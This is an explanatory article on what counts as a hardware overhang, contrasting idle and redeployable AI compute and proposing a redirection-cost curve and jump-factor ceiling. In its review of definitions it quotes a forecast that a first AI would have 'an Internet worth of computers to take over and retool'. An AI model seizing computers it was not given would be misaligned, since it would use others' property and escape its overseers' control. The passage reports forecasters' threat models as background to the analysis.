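# Idle and redeployable compute: what counts as a hardware overhang

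## What is a hardware overhang, and why ask whether the chips are idle?

A hardware overhang is a stock of installed computing hardware that a new artificial intelligence (AI) method could quickly start using. The idea comes from forecasting. If researchers find a much better method while hardware is scarce, its effects arrive only as fast as factories make chips. If the hardware is already in data centres, the effects could arrive within weeks, and the abilities of AI systems would jump instead of improving gradually.

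This stock may include machines that are already in use. Suppose a data centre runs at full load, day and night, answering customers' requests. The company's researchers then find a better way to train models. Three weeks later, without having installed any new chips, the company is using much of the data centre to train a new model by that method, and customers are putting up with slower service. Was there a hardware overhang on the day before the discovery?

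If only spare machines count, there was no overhang, even though the jump still happened. Counting every machine the company could have moved lets us say there was one, but almost any busy computer could do something else if its owner wanted it badly enough, so that definition could cover nearly every computer.

A sudden jump worries people more than steady growth does because those who test and monitor AI systems get no intermediate models to learn from and must rely on safeguards they built for weaker ones. A jump could also bring many copies of a powerful system into use at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page on the term, points out that if the hardware for many such systems already exists, many others would probably run alongside the first.

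### What the chips do

The chips in question are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are built for the arithmetic of AI. A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Running the model means multiplying those parameters with numbers that represent the input, and an accelerator can do far more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. GPUs started out as graphics chips for video games, which need the same kind of mass arithmetic. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

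Training a model and running it consist largely of the same multiplications, so one chip can do either job. Several kinds of work therefore compete for it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model guess each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of guesses adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens a little more probable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and holds that the other techniques mostly harness the intelligence it produces. The usual score is the loss, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model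 assigned to "chocolate" after seeing the first three words, so a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Averaging these losses over all the tokens of a test text gives the model's score.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is when models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants, among other things. Learning this way takes a very large number of attempts, so a good part of the work is running the model.

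Outsiders tend to forget that AI developers also use compute (computing capacity) for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% paid for the final runs behind released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs account for a minor share of this spending at each, even though the companies differ widely in size and business.

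Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the developer itself. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, a unit based on the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. It also reports that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, research and development had the larger share.

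Developers shift these boundaries all the time, so the data centre in the puzzle is a simplified version of an ordinary one. When reinforcement learning began to yield larger gains than further pretraining, developers put their limited training compute there. Epoch AI gives this as the reason GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Owners of data centres also plan for such shifts. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said that the company's cloud business needed "fungibility of the fleet", and that a site built for a large training job would later generate data and serve users.

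### Idle and redeployable compute

"Overhang" can refer to either idle compute or redeployable compute. Idle compute is installed accelerators that no one is using, so using them displaces no other work. Redeployable compute is accelerators, idle or busy, that someone could move to a new method within a stated time and below a stated cost.

An idle chip is like an empty taxi, and a busy but redeployable chip is like a taxi whose driver can drop the passenger at the next corner. A traveller in a hurry who is willing to pay enough can get either, but taking the occupied taxi leaves its passenger without a ride and loses the driver a fare. Redeploying a busy accelerator similarly interrupts the work it was doing. The value of that work is part of the redirection cost, which is everything the owner spends or gives up to move a chip to a new use.

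Redeployable compute is limited to what can be freed within a stated time and cost, because otherwise it could include every computer on earth. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, all serving customers. Its idle compute is zero. The company could free 20,000 chips in a week by making its non-paying users wait, and 60,000 in a month if it also broke some contracts and paid the penalties. Its redeployable compute is then 20,000 chips under the tight limits and 60,000 under the loose ones. If its researchers had been testing a new method on 1,000 chips, they would suddenly have twenty or sixty times as much hardware, depending on how long the company has and how much it will pay.

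Current usage does not settle whether a hardware overhang requires idle chips. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes OpenAI's rapid progress during 2026 partly to the company "taking advantage of a compute overhang". Yet according to Second Thoughts, there was enough demand that year to keep all available chips, old and new, in use. Presumably gw means chips that OpenAI had been using for something else, but gw does not specify this.

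### Why a pretraining stall raises the question

The distinction would matter most after a pretraining stall, a period when larger pretraining runs stop yielding worthwhile gains. Companies commit to chips and buildings well before the runs planned for them. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said in the interview with Patel that the company had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months.

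Suppose a stall began in the middle of such a build-out. Chips already on order would keep arriving, and their owners, having paid for them, would use them for reinforcement learning, experiments and inference, or rent them out. After a couple of years, the installed stock might be several times larger. If someone then found a training method that made very large runs worthwhile again, idle compute would still be zero, but redeployable compute could have grown with every delivery. This reasoning depends on three assumptions, each of which could fail: that deliveries continue for a while after the stall begins, that other work can absorb the chips, and that the chips remain suitable for a large training run.

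Such a stall is hypothetical, since none is under way in late 2026. Using OpenAI's own figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of the company's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

It has some basis in recent events, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead, and that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out the following February. The blog post Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) takes OpenAI's record to show that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It is debatable whether this was a stall. Raschka maintains that pretraining never reached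 a plateau and had merely become boring next to reinforcement learning. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. If so, the lack of improvement is poor evidence about what larger runs would have yielded.

### What people mean by "idle"

"Idle" is also ambiguous. People use it for chips that nobody has bought or rented, chips that someone rents but does not use, and chips that run below their peak speed.

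Unsold capacity seems to have been scarce in 2026. Second Thoughts reports that rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen around 30% by May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds demand for the output of AI models growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Prices are indirect evidence, but owners with many unrented machines usually can't raise rents.

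A hardware overhang consists of installed chips, so chips that have been sold but not yet installed don't count towards it. No new method can use them until they are plugged in. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The other four to eight million could look like unsold stock, but they had buyers and were still in crates or unfinished data centres.

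Rented chips that sit unused are far more common. Cast AI, which sells software for reducing this waste, found an average GPU utilization of 5% across the cloud clusters it measured up to April 2026. The clusters belonged to a broad mix of businesses that had not yet switched on Cast AI's automation, so the figure is a poor guide to the leading AI developers. The average also doesn't distinguish idle chips from lightly used ones.

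Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of idle GPU in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*. They recorded the activity of 756 Nvidia GPUs in an academic cluster, second by second, for 31 days. A GPU counted as "deep idle" when it had no program loaded. It counted as "execution-idle" when a program was loaded but every measure of computing and memory activity stayed below 5%, and data traffic below one gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds. Anything busier counted as active. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs spent 24% of the time deep idle, 15% execution-idle and 61% active. So for 39% of the time, these jobs held chips they were hardly using, for instance because a job was still downloading a large model. The researchers caution that an academic cluster, with its mix of research and serving jobs, does not represent industrial fleets.

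Capacity goes unused partly for administrative reasons. Many clusters give each job exclusive use of its GPUs until its reservation ends, and *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) argues that better sharing could recover much of the lost capacity.

A chip in this state does no work for anyone, so it is idle compute in the strict sense. It may still be of little use to a new training method, because a large training run needs thousands of accelerators with fast connections between them for weeks. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of the Chinese company Alibaba's clusters in which idle GPUs were plentiful in total but were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors, or were reserved by a user. Chips that are busy in a well-connected hall of inference servers may be redeployable even when idle chips elsewhere are not.

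A chip can be fully occupied and still run well below its peak speed, because its job may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers track speed with model FLOP utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, this was about 11% on some 500,000 GPUs, according to The Information, and a researcher at a rival firm said that most competitors found it difficult to get past 40%. The 11% figure does not mean that 89% of xAI's chips were free. Experiments tend to have lower utilization than final training runs, as Denain and Wu note, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

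Going from 11% to 40% would get about 3.6 times as much arithmetic out of the same hardware. This gain would come from better engineering, and the old training method could often benefit from it as much as a new one.

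## Do the published definitions require idle chips?

None of the well-known definitions requires idle chips. Most compare the hardware that exists in the world with the hardware an AI system would need, without discussing what the existing hardware is already doing. The test for each definition is whether a data centre fully busy with other work would count towards the overhang.

### Hardware beyond what one AI needs

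The term goes back at least to 2010, when forecasters were debating what would happen after someone built a human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060 because processing power exceeding the human brain's would soon be cheap and the software would follow within two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg doubts that good software follows from good hardware, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had not improved to match.

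Sandberg argues that if hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest machine its makers can afford, with little left over for a second copy. If software is the last thing missing, hardware will keep improving past the point where it could run such an AI, so by the time somebody writes the program, there will be far more hardware than one copy needs. Sandberg calls this a "hardware overhang", and it would let people run many copies, or faster or bigger versions, straight away. So he expects an early breakthrough to have gradual effects and a late one to have very sharp effects.

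The overhang here is the ratio of the hardware people can get to the hardware one AI needs. Suppose that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, and that the software arrives twenty years after the budget could first buy enough to run one copy. The budget now covers 2¹⁰ copies, or about a thousand. The calculation does not depend on what the machines did during those twenty years, so a busy data centre counts as much as an idle one. Sandberg's examples of a machine for the first AI are the future counterparts of Sequoia, an American government supercomputer, and of "the Google servers", which were in use in 2010. Sandberg mentions these only in passing, though, and in the case without an overhang.

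*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, compares the amount of hardware that high-level machine intelligence needs with the availability of that hardware. "Available" can mean that a machine is idle or that you could obtain it if you tried, and much of the confusion about overhangs comes from this ambiguity.

### Available, cheap or diverted

Salamon (2011) leaves "overhang" undefined. It says software minds "could be ported to any available hardware", and that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run them at far more than human speed. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a prediction by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and would also have "an Internet worth of computers to take over and retool".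 Taking over a computer implies that it belongs to someone else, and retooling it implies that it had another job, so Tallinn's overhang includes busy computers. It also has no limit on cost, because the AI does not pay for them.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) does include price in its definition of a "computing overhang": "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power available to run human-level" AIs. People could copy these AIs across the hardware base until the AIs outnumbered humans. Cheap hardware need not be idle, since a laptop today is cheap by 1990 standards even when it is in use. A busy data centre therefore counts under this definition if its time is cheap to buy, which depends on how much its present users would pay to keep it. The paper does not discuss what would happen to the price once millions of AI copies needed the same machines.

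The best-known use of the idea is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it helps explain how an AI might go from human-level to vastly superhuman in a short time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people (or the AI itself) put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thinks the recalcitrance of hardware may be low, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. That hardware need not be idle, because a project with enough money can buy a busy data centre or outbid the people renting it. In the longer run, according to the guide, high prices might also lead manufacturers to add capacity quickly, but those chips would not have existed at the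 time of the breakthrough.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which large quantities of hardware "can be diverted" to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists, and goes on to discuss what follows if someone "repurposed" it. Both words fit hardware that is already in use better than idle hardware. But the definition doesn't say whether the hardware must already be in use, so idle chips would also qualify.

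A second AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, comes closer to answering the question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. AI Impacts observes that a new audio player can spread to a great many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Human-level AI software, if it appeared now, would be "much better than what computing hardware is already being used for", and might therefore spread fast. The hardware in this example is already in use, and its owners switch it to AI because that use is worth more to them.

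The same page also describes an argument that compares the compute needed to find a workable AGI design, to train a system of that design, and to run the trained system. If the search takes much more compute than training, and training takes much more than running, a developer who finds the right design already has the hardware to train many systems and then run an enormous number of copies. That hardware could have been fully in use for the search until it succeeded. AI Impacts considers this a weak argument for a sudden jump in capability because, as in the audio player example, the new system may only be replacing slightly worse ones.

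LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* instead defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms get much more out of existing machines than the old ones did. The entry applies this to AGI that would need only a small fraction of the "easily available" hardware. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning that could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

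If a data centre had been full of such planning jobs and all the algorithmic progress had arrived overnight, the same jobs would then have needed only one part in 43,000 of its capacity. The real improvement took fifteen years, and planners would surely have thought of larger problems to solve in that time. But a machine that is fully occupied only because its software is inefficient clearly counts towards this kind of overhang.

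### Would anyone leave hardware unused?

Some critics think the concept requires researchers to behave foolishly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's hardware overhang amounts to assuming that AI researchers would "leave money on the table" by going long periods without using the hardware they had. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* would be surprised if a project nearing human-level AI were not already using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap and helps. Another comment there suggests that any overhang would probably have been used up before that point.

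These are good objections to an overhang of idle chips, but they are less convincing when the chips are busy. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, and its best training method gains almost nothing from using more than 1,000 of them. It would make sense for the company to use the other 99,000 to serve customers. If its researchers later find a method that makes good use of 50,000, the company can train on fifty times as many chips as before, without ever having given up income by leaving chips idle.

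This doesn't explain why a new method could suddenly use so much more hardware. One commenter in the reading group suggests that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that extra hardware is useless until someone finds it, but concedes that the sudden discovery would then need explaining. AI Impacts knew of no reason to expect such an opportunity to appear suddenly, unless something else, such as a single decisive algorithm, was discontinuous. On that view, the overhang can make a breakthrough's effects much larger but cannot cause the breakthrough.

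### Should people drop the term?

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, reports that the term has no agreed definition and that he has recently seen researchers use several. When he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thinks this concept is useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. Saying that the hardware is sufficient is therefore uninformative unless you also say how good the methods are.

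If there has to be a standard definition, he proposes that a compute overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". This definition is about training a new AI rather than running copies of a finished one, and it makes the overhang a matter of degree. The deciding factor is how quickly chips can be added to a training run, so chips don't have to be idle to count, and being idle isn't enough. A busy data centre counts if its owner can soon switch it to a training run, but a million idle graphics cards in people's homes mostly don't, because nobody could quickly join them into one large run.

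In the discussion below the post, Stein-Perlman adds that forecasts and decisions should rest on the amount of hardware in use and the amount that a lab could bring into use "if it wanted", not on the world's total supply. For example, a lab that trains on 10,000 accelerators and serves customers with another 90,000 could increase its largest run tenfold by using all of them for training. A rival that rents 10,000 and cannot get any more could not do this, even though the world's total supply is the same for both.

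However, "if it wanted" sets no limit on cost, so the definition would include a lab that could scale up only by ruining its business. The definition also doesn't mention a new method, so a rich company that has been cautious about spending would have a large compute overhang even if its researchers never discovered anything. One commenter complains that the proposal has little to do with Bostrom's question of whether the transition after human-level AI would be sudden or gradual.

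Other commenters use the word differently. To one, it could mean the possibility that we are one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. Another lists seven things they have used it to mean, including the chance of a breakthrough by "a couple hackers in a garage" and the likelihood that controls on compute would change the course of AI research. Only one of the seven directly concerns chips already in use. It covers how far AI is from being the most valuable use of additional compute, and what would change if it became so. In that case, the chips would move to AI because AI developers could pay more for them than their current users.

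Another suggestion is to separate overhangs before and after AGI. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that somebody could invent an algorithm sufficient for AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest size they could reach on some short timescale. This could be because existing methods, with obvious changes, would produce AGI with less than a Manhattan Project's worth of scaling, or because important undiscovered insights would put developers in that position. Developers "could reach" that size by using chips that now do other work, as Stein-Perlman's definition also allows.

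The post-AGI version concerns the first AGI and the better designs that might quickly follow. The commenter first described it as a gap in compute, then corrected this to a gap in intelligence after another reader's question. It is the difference in capability between the first AGI and a more efficient design that uses the same amount of training compute. Because the comparison holds training compute fixed, it doesn't require extra chips, idle or otherwise. The overhang could be large even if every accelerator were busy and nobody could obtain another.

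Stein-Perlman would prefer people to avoid the term or define it each time, and the commenter who listed seven meanings also wants it defined. Defining it is more realistic than avoiding it, because people also use the word for things other than computing hardware.

*Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* includes a table of historical technologies that lists a "hardware overhang" as the reason for Gutenberg's success, because printers had already tackled the harder problem of Chinese characters. Reed, summarising an interview, reports a "product overhang", meaning society could spend years learning to use the AI models it already has.

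### Overhangs after a pause

Debates about pausing AI development now use the term for both idle and busy compute, sometimes side by side. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that divides a growing supply of compute between capability research, safety research and customers. When the developer pauses capability research, safety research and customers can use its share, so the chips stay busy. In the main scenario, capability research starts with half of all compute. A year later, the same amount of research would need only 12.5%, which means total compute has quadrupled. If the developer pauses for that year and then restores capability research to half of all compute, it resumes with four times as much compute for that research as it had before the pause.

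The paper's "overhang worry" is that this faster catch-up could add danger. In the model, an early pause actually lowers the risk of catastrophe, but that result assumes that the danger from each advance grows at most in proportion to speed. The same passage cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute "left unused" under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ended. It also cites *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Chips that were switched off during the pause and chips that were used to serve customers would both be there when it ended, though redeploying the second group would disrupt service to those customers.

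Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the compute that builds up under a slowdown deal to dry tinder. It estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Forethought also describes an "overhang of software techniques". Under the deal, companies publish new algorithms, and a consortium bans the dangerous ones. Unlike busy chips, the banned algorithms are idle, so a company that broke the deal could adopt them almost at once without taking them away from anyone.

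### Unsold goods

Business journalists use "overhang" differently. In a report on housing or oil, a supply overhang is stock that sellers can't sell at the going price, so its size depends on demand. A housing overhang ends when someone buys the last unsold flat, even though the building is still there.

The two senses are easy to confuse because both concern a large amount of hardware and people call both "excess capacity". Suppose cloud companies have rented out every accelerator they own and are raising their prices, but could move a third of the chips to a new training method within a month. A forecaster should expect the method to spread quickly, even though a reader using the business sense would conclude that there is no overhang. The opposite mistake is to treat unsold hardware as ready for use. A manufacturer with 50,000 unsold servers in a warehouse has a supply overhang, but a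 new method can't yet use those servers, or sold chips that are still in crates.

The word "cheap" in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's definition can also be misread. They meant that computing power becomes cheap because the technology keeps improving, which can happen while demand is booming. Computing power also becomes cheap in a glut, when too few people want it, so a falling price alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

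### The case for counting only idle chips

There is still a decent argument for reserving the word "overhang" for idle chips. If busy machines count, the overhang seems to include the servers that run banks and hospitals, every games console and every phone. "There is a hardware overhang" would then mean little more than "there are computers", and the overhang would grow as people built more of them, regardless of what AI researchers did. Idle chips are at least a definite group. You can count them without guessing what payment their owners would accept to give up their current work, and using them requires no one to break a contract or turn a customer away.

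A term specifically for idle chips would also be useful to anyone designing a pause. If an agreement forces companies to keep chips switched off, its designers have created that idle stock and can decide what should happen to it when the agreement ends.

But the limits on cost and time that define redeployable compute exclude the banks' systems and the phones just as well. Nobody could assemble millions of phones into a working training cluster within a month, and a bank would need an enormous payment to shut down its systems. Forecasters already make similar allowances. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, starts from estimates that the world's AI hardware could perform around 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, then cuts this to 10²⁸ because developers could probably not put all of it into training. The tenfold cut is a round guess about how much hardware developers could get access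 to, not a count of idle machines, and it is uncertain by about another factor of ten in either direction.

A definition that counts only idle chips still needs limits on time and cost, because scattered idle accelerators take time and money to connect. With those limits in place, there is no obvious reason to exclude a busy accelerator that would be quicker and cheaper to get.

The drawback of using limits is that people will choose different ones and report overhangs of different sizes. The right limit on cost also depends on the new method, because a company will give up far more of its current business for a method it expects to bring a huge advance than for one that saves a few percent on training.

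## How can one measure compute that is busy but could be moved?

One way to handle people's differing limits is to record how the amount of redeployable compute changes as the limits loosen. Let Q(c, T) be the number of accelerators that one actor, such as a company, could move to the new method within time T at a redirection cost of at most c per chip. If you hold T at one month and raise c from zero, Q at first includes only the chips the company could move without losing anything it values, then grows as the company gives up more valuable work.

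Suppose that in the data centre with 100,000 busy accelerators, making non-paying users wait costs at most $200 a chip and breaking contracts costs at most $3,000 a chip. Then Q($200, one week) is 20,000 and Q($3,000, one month) is 60,000. Someone who says this data centre has no overhang because every chip is busy is reading the curve at c = 0, while an estimate of 60,000 comes from reading it at c = $3,000.

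The curve ranks chips by the cost of moving them, whether or not they are busy. Idle chips are near c = 0 but not exactly at it, because somebody still has to connect them to the others and load the new software. Scattered idle chips may even come later on the curve than busy ones that are already well connected.

The total cost of moving the chips is the sum of their individual costs, or the integral of c over the chips moved. Multiplying c by Q overstates this total because the limit c is the highest cost of moving any one chip. In the data centre above, 20,000 chips cost at most $200 each to move and the next 40,000 cost at most $3,000 each, so the total is no more than $124 million, whereas multiplying all 60,000 chips by $3,000 gives $180 million. The estimate also has to specify how long the chips will be used, since moving a chip for a month forgoes more customer income than moving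 it for a day.

The curve is an accounting tool derived from the definition of redeployable compute, not an established statistic. It assumes that the company can put a price on each chip's present work and would first move the chips whose work is priced lowest. The definition in *Taboo "compute overhang"* leaves open how quickly a lab must be able to scale up its largest training run and at what sacrifice, which the curve specifies with T and c respectively.

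### Whose chips?

Q belongs to one actor, but it is often unclear which one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and for some developers the two differ greatly. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

A rented chip can therefore appear on two curves, the renter's and the owner's. Anthropic can move a chip it rents to a new method if it gives up whatever the chip was doing, and the owner might also get the chip back by breaking the contract or waiting for it to end. Adding up the curves of all the companies in the industry will count such chips twice. Anthropic has reason to worry about losing rented chips, because its three main cloud suppliers also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini,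 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

Some chips that run a developer's model may be missing from the developer's own curve. If a cloud company serves the model to its own customers on its own machines, the developer may have no right to switch those machines to training.

The boundary is hard to find even inside one company. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its fleet among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. The head of DeepMind can redirect only the compute Google has allotted to it, while Google's chief executive could in principle redirect much more, so Google's curve extends well past DeepMind's.

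### Weighting the chips

Weighting each chip by how fast it would do the new task gives a better measure than simply counting chips, which treats them all as equally useful. The weight is the chip's speed on the new task divided by the speed of a chip that already does it. Ten chips with a weight of 0.6 then count as six.

Ratings based on peak speed can miss these differences. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. Denain and Wu therefore assume that developers using H800s achieve a smaller share of that peak. A count of H100-equivalents based on peak speed would still include each H800 as one full H100.

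The weight depends on the task as well as the chip. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak arithmetic and that reinforcement learning uses less, because much of it is inference. A chip that moves from reinforcement learning to pretraining may therefore do more arithmetic per second than before, so its earlier speed is a poor guide to its weight in pretraining.

Software can raise the weights too. According to Forlini, Anthropic has built an "orchestration layer" that decides which of its workloads run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, or GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and the company says this took years of investment. A rival that has only written software for Nvidia chips might have to give a hall of TPUs a weight of zero if T is one month, but a sizable weight if T is two years. But Anthropic's software spreads many separate jobs over different chips,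 which is easier than making different chips work together on one training run.

### The jump factor and its ceiling

The jump factor is the compute available to a method after redirection, divided by the compute it used before. Suppose a company has N equally useful chips and a share s of them already works on the method. Before the move the method has sN chips, and afterwards it can't have more than N, so

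jump factor ≤ N / sN = 1/s

If a tenth of the chips already serves the method, reallocation can multiply its compute by ten at most. If half of them do, it can only double it. When the chips that move have a weight w below one, the ceiling is lower:

jump factor ≤ 1 + w(1 − s)/s

With s at 10% and w at 0.6, that gives 6.4.

A company can gain this factor of ten only once, even if it does so in steps. It might raise the method's share of its compute from 10% to 40% in the spring, a factor of 4, and from 40% to 100% in the autumn, a factor of 2.5. After that it has no more compute to move, and the method's compute grows only as fast as the company gets new chips.

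The derivation assumes that T is too short for new deliveries and that the company doesn't buy or rent chips from anyone else, though it could do so at a rising price. It also concerns the number of chips, not the total arithmetic in a run. A company can double the arithmetic without moving any chips by letting the run last twice as long.

The ceiling on the jump factor can rise a lot during a pretraining stall, because fleets have been growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, growing about 17-fold in two years. Suppose a company has 10% of its chips on its largest run when a two-year stall begins, and its fleet then grows at that pace. If the run stays the same size and every new chip goes to customers and experiments, the run's share falls to about 0.6% and the ceiling rises from 10 to about 170. This is an extreme case, since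 the company would probably let its largest run grow a little, if only for reinforcement learning.

### A lab with a million chips

A hypothetical lab has 1,000,000 accelerators. It uses 100,000 for its frontier training run, the large run meant to produce its next leading model, 250,000 for experiments, and 600,000 for inference. The other 50,000 are idle. The lab's researchers then find a better training method, so the lab switches the frontier run to it and starts adding chips from elsewhere.

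| Chips moved to the new method | Number | Running total | Jump factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier run | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Idle chips | 50,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Experiments | 250,000 | 400,000 | 4 |
| Half of inference | 300,000 | 700,000 | 7 |
| The rest of inference | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

A forecaster who counts only idle chips would underestimate how large the lab's next run could be. Of the 900,000 chips outside the frontier run, only 50,000 are idle, which is enough to make the next run 1.5 times as large as the last. If the lab also stopped its experiments, it could make the run four times as large without turning away any customers. If it also served half as many requests, it could make the run seven times as large.

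Suppose the inference chips are only 60% as efficient at training as the others, perhaps because the links between them are slower. The 300,000 chips from the first half of the inference fleet then count as 180,000, and the factor of 7 becomes 5.8. With the whole inference fleet, the factor is 7.6 instead of 10.

If each inference chip earns $3 an hour, a lab that moves 300,000 of them to training for 30 days gives up $648 million (300,000 chips × 720 hours × $3), or $2,160 per chip. Because of the lower efficiency, the lab gets the equivalent of only 180,000 good training chips, at a cost of $3,600 each.

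The result depends heavily on the rent of $3 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that a GPU rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and the lower price would halve the bill. But the lab pays the same rent whatever its chips are doing, so by moving them it loses the income from customers, which may be higher than the rent. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over $2 of revenue for every dollar of compute. If the invented lab did equally well on chips that rent for $3 an hour, the 30 days would cost it about $1.3 billion in revenue. It could reduce this loss by cutting off its least profitable customers first.

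The experiments are harder to value, since nobody pays for them directly. The discovery may itself reduce the loss from stopping them. If many of the 250,000 chips were testing small improvements to the old method, those tests lost most of their value when the new one was found. The curve can therefore shift overnight, making more chips available at little loss.

OpenAI actually gives a smaller share of its compute to the frontier run. If final runs still took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2025, as they had in 2024, then Epoch AI's roughly even split between research and inference gives final runs about 5% of the company's compute, other research and development 45%, and inference 50%. The ceiling would then be 20, and the company could reach 10 without taking compute from inference. This calculation mixes two years and treats shares of spending as shares of chips.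 It also averages over a whole year. If final runs were under way for only a quarter of the time, they used about 20% of the compute while they lasted, and the ceiling during a run was 5. Inference's share has also grown quickly. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, which was between a quarter and a third of its total, so by 2025 more of its chips were in the part of the curve where moving them means losing customers. Anthropic still spent more on research than on inference in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training and, Epoch AI infers from press reports, $2.7 billion for serving its models.

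### A thousandfold or tenfold?

The jump factor depends on the starting point used. Suppose the researchers in the invented lab found the new method on 1,000 chips, and the lab then ran it on all 1,000,000. The method's compute has grown by a factor of 1,000, while the lab's largest training run has grown from 100,000 chips to 1,000,000, a factor of 10.

Both numbers are correct. The first measures how far the researchers are going beyond anything they have tested. The second matters more to outsiders who follow the lab's releases, because they will compare the new model with the last one. The difference they see will reflect ten times as many chips, combined with any advantage the method has on the same number of chips. If the method gets three times as much out of each chip, the new run is equivalent to using the old method with 30 times as many chips as the old frontier run. The original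 test was equivalent to using the old method with 3,000 chips. It would have produced a model far weaker than those already on sale, so nobody outside the lab would have had a reason to notice it.

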